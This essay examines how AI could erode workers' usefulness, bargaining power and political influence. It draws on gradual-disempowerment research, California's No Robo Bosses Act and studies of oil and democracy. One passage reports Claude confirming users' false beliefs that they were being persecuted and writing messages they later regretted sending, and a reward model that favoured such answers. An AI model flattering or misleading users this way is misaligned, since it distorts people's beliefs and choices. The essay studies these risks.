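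This assumes that AI will surpass people in order of general ability, starting with the least able. The tests described earlier show a more uneven pattern. AI does some legal and financial work well but fails at transcribing music, and robots can't yet do a plumber's job. A clever analyst could easily lose her job before a plumber who left school at 16. And if AI did surpass people in order of ability and kept improving, it would eventually surpass everyone, so the "underclass" would include the most able people too.

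Amodei has also made a more hopeful argument. Fortune (2026) reports that in May he invoked the Jevons paradox, in which people buy so much more of something when it gets cheaper that total spending or use goes up. If AI did 90 per cent of a job, demand for the result could grow enough to keep people busy with the other 10 per cent. Sun replies in *notes on AI, labor, and China* that the increased demand is for the product, which helps workers only as long as making it still takes people.

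Sun reports that most economists and AI experts do not expect a permanent underclass. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* goes further and argues that AI will not create one, but a welfare state built for a world without work might. The two disagree partly about what "underclass" means. Sun traces the word to the 1960s, when it described factory workers whom automation had left behind. In the later debate that City Journal recalls, it meant people who lived on benefits though they could work. City Journal's warning makes sense while there are jobs that people on benefits could take, but it would not apply to people whom no employer would hire at a wage they could live on.

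### Market value, power and worth

"Useful" can refer to a person's market value, her usefulness to people in power, or her worth to herself and those around her. A change in one need not affect the others.

The bookkeeper in Restrepo's model earned £20 an hour, the cost of the compute that could replace her. If a new algorithm cut that cost to £4 and she had no other skill to sell, her pay would fall to £4, even though she was just as skilled and her clients' accounts were just as accurate. A low wage therefore can't show that a person is worth little.

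Much of what people value is unpaid. A father who reads to his daughter every night earns nothing for it, and she would not swap him for someone who reads better.

A group's usefulness to people in power depends on what would happen if it stopped cooperating. A government notices within days when refuse collectors strike, but it might never notice a strike by portrait painters, some of whom earn far more. Amodei told the news site Axios that democracy's balance of power relies on the average person "having leverage through creating economic value", and that things become "kind of scary" without it. People could lose that leverage even if they still had enough to live on.

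People can also keep an income after their work has lost its market value. Amodei has written that it may be feasible to pay employees "long after they are no longer providing economic value in the traditional sense", and that Anthropic is considering options for its own staff. An employee in that position would have a salary but no bargaining power, because the company would lose nothing if she left.

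The writer Stephen Downes objects to the whole discussion of usefulness. He argues that being economically useless is bad only if people need to be useful to survive, which they wouldn't if AI produced everything. He is right that being useless to employers would then not be bad in itself. But somebody would still have to decide who received what AI produced, and people who could no longer bargain by withholding their work would have less say in that decision.

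### Why the line keeps moving

The market puts a price on skills, and each person has several. Sun imagines an image generator that helps a senior designer try out ideas for a brand but replaces a junior one who draws illustrations for the company blog. If image generators later learned to develop a brand from scratch, they would replace the senior designer too.

Whether a worker is useful also depends on the employer. In another of Sun's examples, a fast-growing start-up gives its engineers an AI coding tool and keeps hiring, because it has more features to build than its staff can handle. An older software company with falling growth buys the same tool, dismisses half its engineers and hires nobody. An engineer who is useless to the older company could find work at the start-up a month later.

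A skill's value also depends on how many people have it. China expanded university enrolment from 1999 and, according to Sun, now has too many young graduates for its office jobs and too few factory workers. Urban youth unemployment was high for years before AI could have caused it. Sun's 24-year-old cousin told her that people in China can't find jobs "because there are too many people". Low pay can protect a worker from automation. One Chinese commenter on Sun's essay argued that AI could not profitably replace someone earning 3,000 yuan a month, and that Americans earning more than $100,000 a year were the most exposed.

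Whether a worker counts as useful also depends on customers' incomes. When Sun's therapist doubled her hourly rate, Sun stopped going and began talking to Claude more. The therapist was no worse at her job, and a richer client might have stayed. Sun fears that many people could end up serving the very rich while relying on cheap digital services themselves.

The value of human work could still fall generally. If AI could do every task cheaply, moving to another firm or learning another skill would not help. Until then, whether a person counts as "useful" or "useless" depends on whether an employer wants their skill at a given price at a particular time, so a person can go from one to the other without changing.

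### Software that ranks workers

Employers already use software that sorts workers. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90 per cent of American managers said they had at least one tool that automates part of management, compared with 79 per cent in Europe and 40 per cent in Japan. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* cites figures from the trade publication HR Dive, according to which one in four managers uses AI "often or all the time" to help decide whom to dismiss.

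A ranking of workers can mislead if it uses a poor measure. Suppose a system ranks staff by the number of cases they close in a year. One employee closes 100 a month but spends three months on medical leave, and finishes the year with 900. A colleague who closes 80 a month and takes no leave finishes with 960. If the firm dismisses whoever ranks lowest, it loses the more productive of the two because she was ill.

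Employees at Meta similarly allege that the company used biased AI tools that "disproportionately selected" people who had taken medical leave as candidates for dismissal. The office of Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, says that workplace monitoring software has led to people being fired by mistake. Neither claim establishes how often such errors happen.

McNerney wrote California's No Robo Bosses Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision with either the data behind the software's output or other evidence, such as personnel files and interviews with witnesses. Employers can't use an output that the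 reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. They must also tell the employee in writing that they relied primarily on the software.

The Act does not define "primarily relies", so an employer could claim that the score was only one of several factors. Corroboration may also miss important errors. A reviewer who checked the case numbers in the example would find that the employee had closed 900, but he would discover the mistake only if he looked up why. Like the loan officer described earlier, he might not have time to do that.

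The Act also leaves out hiring. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that a broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, and protected contractors as well as employees. So far, AI seems to have reduced hiring more than it has caused dismissals, so the Act would not protect many of the people AI affects. Applicants may never learn that software rejected them without anyone reading their applications.

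From January 2027, another new California law will require employers to say in mass layoff notices which jobs and functions they are automating, if automation is wholly or substantially the cause. Neither law stops a firm from replacing its staff with AI. China may be stricter. Sun cites an analysis of a Beijing labour arbitration case, which found that dismissing someone because AI can now do the job violates China's Labour Contract Law.

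### Would anyone miss the work?

Restrepo argues that work has given people recognition as well as income, because they knew their efforts made society better off and that others would miss them if they stopped. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in an AGI economy "we would not be missed".

In the earlier example where human work accounts for 1 per cent of output, output would fall by only half a per cent if half the workforce stopped working. Workers could therefore lose the knowledge that society relies on them, even if their wages held up.

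But hardly anyone is indispensable to the whole economy even now. If one nurse resigns, national output barely changes, but her patients miss her, and so do the colleagues who have to cover her shifts. An AGI economy would take away this kind of recognition only if the ward no longer needed nurses either. Even then, friends, families and football teams could still miss people who didn't turn up.

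Losing a job today can do lasting harm, and not only financially. Sun recalls that when imports from China destroyed American factory jobs, the affected towns suffered badly, even though jobs appeared elsewhere and the country grew richer. In parts of Pennsylvania, hospitals replaced steelworks as employers, but some former steelworkers refused to retrain, and the care jobs were badly paid and as brutal as the factory work. These towns lost wages, status and familiar routines together, so their experience can't show how much of the suffering came from the loss of work itself.

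The American Bazaar reports an investor's account of AI founders and employees who struggle with identity and purpose after becoming rich enough to stop working while very young. This is an anecdote about an unusual group, many of whose friends presumably still work long hours, but it suggests that money alone may not replace what a job provides.

Some young Chinese people have chosen to work very little, a practice known as *tangping*, or lying flat. Sun describes artists who can live on a few hours' work a day because the cost of living is low, and who spend the rest of their time with friends in internet cafés. Others become "full-time children", who do housework and keep their parents company in return for pay. Both groups live without a conventional career, but Sun calls *tangping* a niche and points out that full-time children are living on their parents' savings.

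None of these people lives in a society where nobody needs to work. A man of 60 who has lost his job may spend his days much as a pensioner of 66 does, but only the younger man has to explain to his neighbours why he isn't working. If nobody had a job, that embarrassment would probably fade, but he might still miss having a routine and people who depend on him.

There is also a good case for welcoming the change. Some jobs give people little besides money. Sun reports that food couriers in Chinese cities earn about $14 a day for intense and often dangerous work. A courier with another income might not miss it. Harari worries that people without work would fill their days with drugs and virtual worlds, and that this would destroy the liberal belief that human life is sacred. But many pensioners spend their afternoons watching television, and few people think those pensioners' lives no longer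 matter.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would rather keep people in work by paying for many more jobs in teaching and nursing, where human company matters. He told Sun that someone who might have become a customer service agent could train as a teaching assistant instead. Helping a child learn to read would give that assistant a reason to go to work. The benefit of a make-work job is less obvious, although the Chinese parks where Sun saw more gardeners than seemed necessary were also beautiful, clean and free to enter.

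Both Clark's teaching assistant and the courier who gives up work would need someone else to pay for the life they had chosen. A pensioner can enjoy her free time partly because she has a legal right to her pension and can vote to defend it. Without those rights, people freed from work could lose their income whenever those who controlled it changed their minds.

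## How could losing work lead to losing power?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, and that this reason would disappear if AI did the work instead. People could then gradually lose their influence over all three, a process called gradual disempowerment. A pensioner, for example, can use her vote to defend her pension only while governments respond to votes. This loss of influence could happen without anyone seizing power, even if AI systems always obeyed their instructions and each decision to use them looked sensible at the time.

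The process could still be quick. The blogger Zvi points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" contrasts with a sudden takeover and may mean only a few years.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims, in this order:

| Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will. | Observation |
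| 2. People keep them that way by deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and also because the systems depend on human work and thought. | Observation, with a theory of the cause |
| 3. If the systems depend less on people, people will have less influence over them, and the results may drift away from what people want. | Prediction |
| 4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. | Prediction |
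| 5. Trouble in one system makes trouble in the others worse, for example when companies use their wealth to shape laws. | Observation, extended into a prediction |
| 6. If the systems drift far enough together, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently. In the extreme case, humanity could die out. | Prediction |

The argument rests mainly on the prediction that people lose influence when institutions need them less. Experience so far neither confirms nor refutes this, because no country has yet been able to do without human labour. Governments pay for the care of many people who will never work again, which suggests that usefulness isn't the only source of influence. But those people have votes, and relatives whose work the economy needs.

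The argument also depends on failures spreading from the economy to government. Otherwise, people who had lost influence over the economy could elect a government that restored it.

The opening observation is itself open to dispute. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the whole framework depends on how well institutions serve people today, so everything that follows would need re-examining if that estimate were wrong. Zvi thinks institutions often serve people badly, and that people do well anyway because modern economies produce enough to absorb a lot of waste. He also notes that many dictatorships have ignored their people's wishes while relying on their work. Those rulers still had to keep people alive and able to produce and fight. Being needed for their work may therefore guarantee people much less than good government, but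 losing even that minimum protection would be serious.

### Explicit and implicit control

People control institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and implicitly when institutions serve them as a side effect of needing them. Implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a large institution work without it.

Passengers who dislike a town bus company's timetable can exercise explicit control by complaining or voting for a council that will change it. But the company also needs its 200 drivers to be able to afford to live nearby, so it has an interest in the town's housing, schools and clinics. It can't run a timetable that the drivers find unbearable. And a driver who sees an old man hurrying towards the stop may wait for him, even if the rules forbid it.

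If AI drove the buses, passengers could still complain and vote. But the company would no longer have its own reason to care about housing or schools, because its buses would need only a depot and electricity. The buses would wait for the old man only if someone had thought to instruct them to and waiting was worth the delay.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) say in *Position*, the shorter conference version of the argument, that AI can also weaken explicit control. Unions lose leverage, as described earlier, and people with less money have less influence as customers. Votes can matter less too, even if every election is fair. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes officials who don't understand the AI systems behind key public services well enough to change them. Zvi adds that the threat of physical rebellion also restrains rulers today, but he expects it to fade.

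### How people lose their say in the economy

A worker who loses her job loses influence over her employer, who no longer needs her. She also loses influence over what is produced, because wages fund most of the spending that guides production. When she has less to spend, shops have less reason to stock what she likes.

People could lose influence over production without becoming poorer. Suppose an economy produces £100 billion a year and households spend £70 billion of it. AI then raises output to £1,000 billion. Households, now living on benefits and savings, still spend £70 billion, and prices haven't changed, so they can buy as much as before. But their share of spending has fallen from 70 to 7 per cent. A builder choosing between flats and a data centre, or an engineer choosing between medicines and chips, now has far more to gain from serving whoever spends the other 93 per cent.

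Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but may live well, or even better than before. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs.

Competition for scarce resources could turn the first condition into the second. Suppose the households in the example spend £10 billion of their £70 billion on electricity at 10p a unit. If demand from data centres raises the price to 50p, the same electricity costs £50 billion, and households have £20 billion left for everything else instead of £60 billion, even though their income hasn't changed. Households could ask the government to reserve some electricity for homes, but by then the companies competing for it would account for most of the economy and might provide much of the government's revenue.

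Absolute disempowerment need not follow, because supplies of energy and food might grow fast enough for everyone, but relative disempowerment could still be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that people might remain numerous and prosperous while losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. By its definition, the loss is permanent only if people have no realistic way to reverse it. A population whose members lived comfortably, and in some cases happily, would meet that definition if it could not change how AI ran things.

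Somebody must own the 93 per cent in the example, and if the owners are people, they have become extraordinarily powerful. In reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, Zvi therefore proposes a seventh assumption. He expects the competitive pressure described earlier to make owners let AI systems act more and more on their own. If he is wrong, people without capital could lose their influence to those who own capital.

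### When ideas no longer need people

A similar argument applies to culture, meaning the ideas, stories and customs that people pass on. Until recently, an idea could last only if people thought of it, repeated it and chose to keep it. Ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to die out with them. A sect that persuaded its members to stop eating, for example, would soon have no members left. This limit was always loose, since smoking and war have killed many millions of people and both continue, but it ruled out the worst cases.

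AI can weaken the limit because it can take over all three parts of the process. It can write the sect's sermons, recommend them to the people most likely to listen, and produce more of the ones that do best. The sect's ideas could then keep spreading even after all its members had starved.

As long as people choose what to watch and read, culture will still have to offer something they want. But entertainment that holds people's attention for an evening can be bad for them over a year, and AI can test thousands of versions to find the one that holds attention best. 80,000 Hours imagines media companies using AI to make more and more addictive entertainment, which develops into a way to persuade people and influence politics. Human audiences could also become less important if AI agents read the news for people and decide what to pass on, because writers would then have a reason to write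 what the agents are likely to pass on.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that disempowerment starts with culture. People form their values through culture and use those values to govern the economy and the state. A distorted culture would therefore lead to bad politics, then to bad regulation and faster adoption of AI, which would distort culture further. As evidence that this has begun, the paper says that social media recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections. But the work it cites dates from 2014, so it cannot show what such algorithms have done since. Disempowerment also does not have to start with culture, because workers can lose their bargaining power while their values stay the same.

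### Why one failure could cause another

People usually deal with a failure in one part of society by using their power in another. If companies treat workers badly, voters can demand a new law. If the government refuses, newspapers can embarrass it, and unions can pay for a campaign. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken all of these checks at once, leaving each less able to correct the others.

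Cheaper AI labour could weaken workers' legal protection by giving companies a reason to spend money opposing it. In an invented example, a country has 100,000 customer support agents, who each cost their employers £30,000 a year. AI takes over the work of half of them for a tenth of the cost, which saves the companies £1.35 billion a year. Parliament then considers a law entitling every customer to speak to a person. The companies would have to rehire 20,000 agents, at an extra cost of £540 million a year, so as a group they would gain from spending any smaller sum to stop the law.

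The agents' union charges its members £100 a year. It used to collect £10 million, but with half the jobs gone it collects £5 million. The companies pay for lobbyists and for advertisements about lower prices, and the law doesn't pass. The companies then replace another 30,000 agents. When a similar law comes up three years later, the union has £2 million to spend, and fewer members of parliament have a call centre in their constituency.

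In this example, replacing workers gives the companies more money to fight the law and leaves the workers with less to defend it. The companies could also use AI to produce advertisements and draft arguments, which would make persuasion cheaper.

Losing work doesn't have to lead to losing power. The customer service agents who lost their jobs can still vote, and so can the much larger number of customers who hate talking to machines. Each company might leave the lobbying to its rivals, since it would benefit from their success without paying. Lawmakers can also strengthen workers' protection while AI spreads, as California did with its No Robo Bosses Act, though we can't tell from one law whether employers' influence is growing.

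*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like this one assume AI will keep improving without interruption. A long war or a shortage of chips could stop the process halfway, with unions weakened but most people still in work. Unions and voters would then have time to recover, though they might not use it.

### What would show that it was happening?

A falling labour share would fit the argument but could not establish it, because the share began to fall long before AI could have caused the decline. Widespread use of AI would not establish it either. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* observes that even if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered, and many would be glad of the help.

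Better evidence for the central prediction would be that institutions respond less to people as they rely less on human labour. For example, two similar towns, one with human bus drivers and one with driverless buses, might each cut their evening service and receive complaints from 500 residents. If towns with drivers usually restored the service and towns without them usually didn't, this would support the prediction. The comparison would have to cover many towns, because a council that automates its buses may already care less about passengers.

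Researchers would also need to see people try to regain control and fail. People might vote for a change that never happens because nobody can alter the AI systems involved, or a company might take decisions back from AI and lose so much business that it hands them back. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which a board overrules its AI and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. The early stages of losing power could look like success, since the first firms and politicians to rely on AI would be beating their rivals.

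Finally, for the argument to hold, people in regions or occupations that lost income to AI would have to go on to lose more legal protection or public services than people in similar ones that didn't. If people's share of income fell steeply but voters still got the taxes, services and rules they asked for, that would count against the argument.

No study has yet followed all of these steps. Attempts so far either use models or address narrower questions, such as how people use AI or how it behaves towards them. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website that one person maintains, collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. These indicators can show where people rely on AI, but they cannot by themselves separate uses that help people from uses that weaken them.

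### What people's conversations with AI show

The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this study and the earlier *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, someone might ask Claude whether her partner is manipulative. If Claude says yes without question, she may come to believe something false. If it tells her what matters in a relationship, she may adopt its priorities in place of her own. If it writes a breakup message and she sends it unchanged, she may have done something she didn't want to do.

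Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* mainly measures whether a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, because a transcript rarely shows what the person truly values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential for distortion in the rest from "none" to "severe". The potential was severe in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were far more common, at between one in 50 and one in 70 for each type.

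The rates were highest on personal subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. In the worst cases, Claude confirmed people's beliefs that spies or relatives were persecuting them, or wrote dozens of romantic messages for them to send word for word. People usually asked for these responses. Claude seldom invented falsehoods, and more often agreed too readily with what someone already believed.

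Some people seem to have been harmed. In about one conversation in 2,100, there were signs that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In about one in 5,600, someone had acted on Claude's advice or sent a message it wrote, and showed signs of regretting it. A typical comment was "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude.

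People rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than others. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that people had acted against their own values, but people who had acted on false beliefs remained satisfied. This matters for the argument about culture because AI companies have long used people's approval to train their models, so behaviour that pleases users in the moment can spread even if it harms them later. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind companies use to score answers during training. It sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

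Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases of potential disempowerment became more common among the conversations that users rated. The cause could be a change in what people rate. For example, if 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are potentially disempowering and 500 are complaints about simple errors, the potentially disempowering share is 2 per cent. If a better model eliminates those errors, the same 20 conversations make up 4 per cent of the remaining 500.

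The severity ratings are also rough. Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a conversation rated moderate by the model could be one a person would rate severe. The study covers one company's product, and the company used its own models to rate the conversations.

The study's larger limitation here is that it measures only what happens to individuals in conversation. By its definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his values. An accountant who lost her job to AI and then got accurate advice from Claude about claiming benefits would count as a success. Sharma and colleagues suggest one way that effects on individuals could spread to society. Before AI replaces people outright, people who use AI will compete with people who don't. If the users win because they are faster,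 but let the AI's judgement replace their own, more and more important work will reflect values that nobody chose.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) uses simulated users to test AI assistants on six kinds of behaviour that affect people's control over their lives. The assistants showed low to moderate support for human agency. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding manipulation of users' values, so an overall score can hide the problem that matters most for culture.

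### Models of lost control

Mathematical models can make the idea of lost influence more precise. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares two outcomes for a person who takes advice from an AI:

disempowerment = what she could have achieved alone − what she can expect to achieve after relying on the AI

The model measures both against her original goals. Suppose a saver would have made £5,000 by herself but can expect only £4,000 after years of relying on an AI adviser, partly because she can no longer manage without it. Her disempowerment is then £1,000. The model leaves out the main danger in the argument about culture, which is that the adviser could change what she wants, for example by giving her a taste for gambling.

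Moon and Boudreaux's (2026) model of group decisions comes closer to the original argument. Their report from the research organisation RAND, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, looks at which groups of members can decide an outcome by agreeing. On a five-member board that decides by majority, any three members who agree can settle a decision, and there are ten possible groups of three. If AI systems take two seats, only one of those groups is all human, so the three remaining people can outvote the AI systems only if they all agree.

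People can also lose influence because the board gets smaller, or because an AI system chooses which proposals reach it. If the board sees only two of twenty proposals, its five human members may decide very little, even though they vote freely. By definition, the process ends with a single group deciding everything, but that group could be a few powerful people rather than AI systems.

Counting the decision-making positions people hold can miss a loss of real control. The hurried loan officer described earlier still has a formal say in every loan, even if she approves everything. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* lists this kind of rubber-stamping as a sign of disempowerment and suggests interviewing people about how they use AI instead of relying on adoption figures alone.

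Forecasts of when people would lose control permanently are much weaker. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models a society that becomes less able to govern itself as it delegates more to AI. It assumes that this ability declines by 8 per cent a year, which by itself would halve it in about eight years. The paper also tests rates from 3 to 15 per cent, which give halving times from 23 years down to just over four. The 8 per cent figure comes from research on outsourcing and on people who rely on AI, not from measurements of governments. One study the paper cites found that people lost 10 to 15 per cent of a skill per month, which would come to more than 70 per cent in a year.

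Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making if they needed to. A benefits office might switch off its AI system for a week each year and record how many claims its staff could still decide, and how many of those decisions were right. If these numbers fell every year, the office would be losing its ability to take back control, even if claimants were more satisfied than ever.

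## Would a state still serve citizens it does not need?

A state that could raise money, keep order and run its offices without its people would have fewer reasons to serve them, though it might still do so because they could vote. No state has been in that position. The closest comparison is with countries that depend largely on oil revenue. Since about 1980, governments with a lot of oil money have been less likely to become democratic, but some countries that were firmly democratic before they found oil have remained democratic.

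### What governments need from people

Governments have always needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that this need did much to make states more inclusive. A country that competes through skilled work needs schools, for example, and a government that wants a motivated army has a reason to give ordinary people political rights. AI could remove the state's need for people in taxation, the security forces, law and administration.

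Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, of which £60 billion comes from taxes on people's pay and spending. If people withheld a tenth of those taxes in protest, it would lose 6 per cent of its revenue. If AI companies then grew until the government raised £200 billion, only £10 billion of it from people, it would lose 0.5 per cent to the same protest. Governments today rely on most people paying without being forced to, so they have a reason to keep taxes tolerable and spend some of the money on things people want. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to do either.

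Soldiers and police officers limit what a government can do because they can refuse orders. They also have families, so a government that badly mistreats the groups it recruits from risks a coup, or a revolt that its forces won't stop. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the hardliners' coup in Moscow collapsed within days. But refusal doesn't always work. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, and the government sent in the army without him.

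Drones and robots that obeyed every order would remove even this imperfect protection. AI could also search messages and camera footage for signs of a planned protest, so the police could arrest the organisers before a crowd gathered. A ruler would still need engineers to maintain these systems, but a few hundred engineers are easier to keep loyal than an army.

Laws also leave room for human judgement. An official can accept a late benefits form from a woman who was in hospital, while an AI system might refuse it. Officials who think a policy is cruel can delay it, tell a journalist about it or resign. But officials can also take bribes or turn away people whose accents they dislike. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could reduce petty corruption and improve public services. They worry that if AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, the rules could become too complex for people to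 understand or challenge without more AI.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, likens income from AI to income from oil. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". One explanation is that many of them are rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend little on taxing their citizens. A rentier state can pay its bills even if its people are too poorly educated to earn much.

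Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. AI could remove the financial reason. Suppose a government spends £100,000 on a child's schooling, and that schooling later raises the tax she pays by £150,000. If AI reduces that increase to £10,000, the government loses £90,000 on every child it educates. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to pay for them.

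Drago and Laine go further than Kulveit and colleagues, expecting states to cut public spending by default and leave most people unable to support themselves. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states mainly to illustrate how governments could become less responsive, and think people might still live well on redistributed income. Drago and Laine also expect AI companies to become rentiers, earning money from every business that uses AI in place of workers. A state that taxed these companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind states that didn't.

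They think AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives a country like Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and its people's skills. AI keeps improving, so a government funded by it would have much less reason to prepare to do without it.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If the corporate tax share rose towards those levels, they would see it as a sign that the curse was taking hold. But Norwegians are among the richest and best-governed people in the world, so a government's source of revenue is not enough to predict how it will treat its people.

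Taken alone, the financial argument also wrongly implies that governments would not pay for people who will never work again. Governments already do, and those people can vote. For the curse to take hold in a democracy, votes would have to stop mattering as well. Drago and Laine accept that incentives do not determine what a society will do, and they think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. Much therefore depends on whether democracy can last when the government no longer needs its people's money.

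### Does oil money weaken democracy?

A 1987 book edited by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani made the idea of the rentier state widely known. In Beblawi's definition, foreigners pay the rents, the state receives them directly, and only a few people help to produce them. According to the theory, such a state can tax its people lightly and spend generously, which gives them less reason to demand a say in government.

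Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to test whether those that relied more on oil exports scored lower five years later on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. He accounted for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and each state's earlier score. Relying on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 was associated with a score about 1.5 points lower. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and usually brings the state little direct income.

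Taxes seem to explain only part of oil's effect on democracy. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales were more democratic, but accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 per cent. Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy. Heavy taxes had caused revolts there, but people who revolt against a tax may only want to stop paying it.

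Comparisons between countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when it struck oil in 1938, so oil cannot be the original reason it isn't a democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dealt with this problem by comparing each country with its own past, which removes the influence of lasting differences between countries. They used data from 1800 to 2006 and found no evidence that oil made countries less democratic. Ross's result also relied on comparisons between countries, and he reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared countries with their own past.

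Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Most of the 207 years of data are of little use for testing the effect of oil, because no country produced any before 1860 and only four produced more than $100 worth per person as late as 1949. From 1940 to 1980, countries above that threshold became democratic at almost the same rate as others. After 1980, countries below it became democratic more than twice as often as those above it. This effect remained when Andersen and Ross compared countries with their own past, as Haber and Menaldo had done.

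Their explanation is that governments did not receive most of the money until the 1970s. Before then, a handful of foreign companies controlled production in most oil-exporting countries and kept most of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. If this is right, oil weakens democracy only when the government receives the money from it.

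The theory also implies that governments should become more accountable when oil revenue falls. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil output had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Before the peak, these countries' democracy scores followed the average trend for the group. Fifteen years after the peak, the scores were about 9 percentage points above that trend, and about 13 points above in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, pro-democracy protests became more common and elections became more competitive.

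This is some of the best evidence for the theory, because when oil production peaks depends partly on geology. Other events could still have coincided with a peak, although Andersen and colleagues think this unlikely. The former oil powers also remained much less democratic than countries that had never produced oil, so any recovery was slow and incomplete.

Other researchers doubt that a general curse exists. Smith and Waldner (2021) argue that scholars have mistaken the effects of particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide pattern. For example, oil might have helped a tiny monarchy avoid being absorbed by its neighbours. The data would then contain an extra undemocratic oil state, even if oil had never made any country less democratic. Ross's results are consistent with this objection, at least in part. When he accounted separately for the Arabian Peninsula, the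 estimated effect of oil shrank by about 60 per cent but did not disappear.

*Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) reports substantial evidence that large oil wealth makes authoritarian rule more stable, although researchers still disagree about whether the political resource curse exists. *Ballots over Barrels*, by the same two researchers, found that a huge oil discovery in Guyana, which holds competitive elections, had not transformed politics as the theory predicts. The evidence suggests that AI income would help dictators keep power, but not that it would turn established democracies into dictatorships.

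### Norway, Kuwait and Oman

When Norway discovered oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. It put much of the money into a public fund that is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Politicians who wanted to keep the money for themselves would have had to get past voters, judges and journalists who were already used to checking the government.

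In Kuwait, the ruling family had fewer such limits on its power. Ross cites the political scientist Jill Crystal, who found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, since the merchants lost some of their influence over their rulers when the rulers found another source of money. But the political scientist Michael Herb, who has studied Kuwait, argues that oil affects politics in several ways, which can have opposite effects. He therefore thinks we can learn more from careful case studies than from worldwide averages.

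Masi and Ricciuti also found that oil affects democracy differently in different countries. According to Drago and Laine, most countries in the study became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not.

A government without democratic institutions may still treat its people well. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s and later had similar resource income per person. In Oman, public services expanded quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the wealth, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

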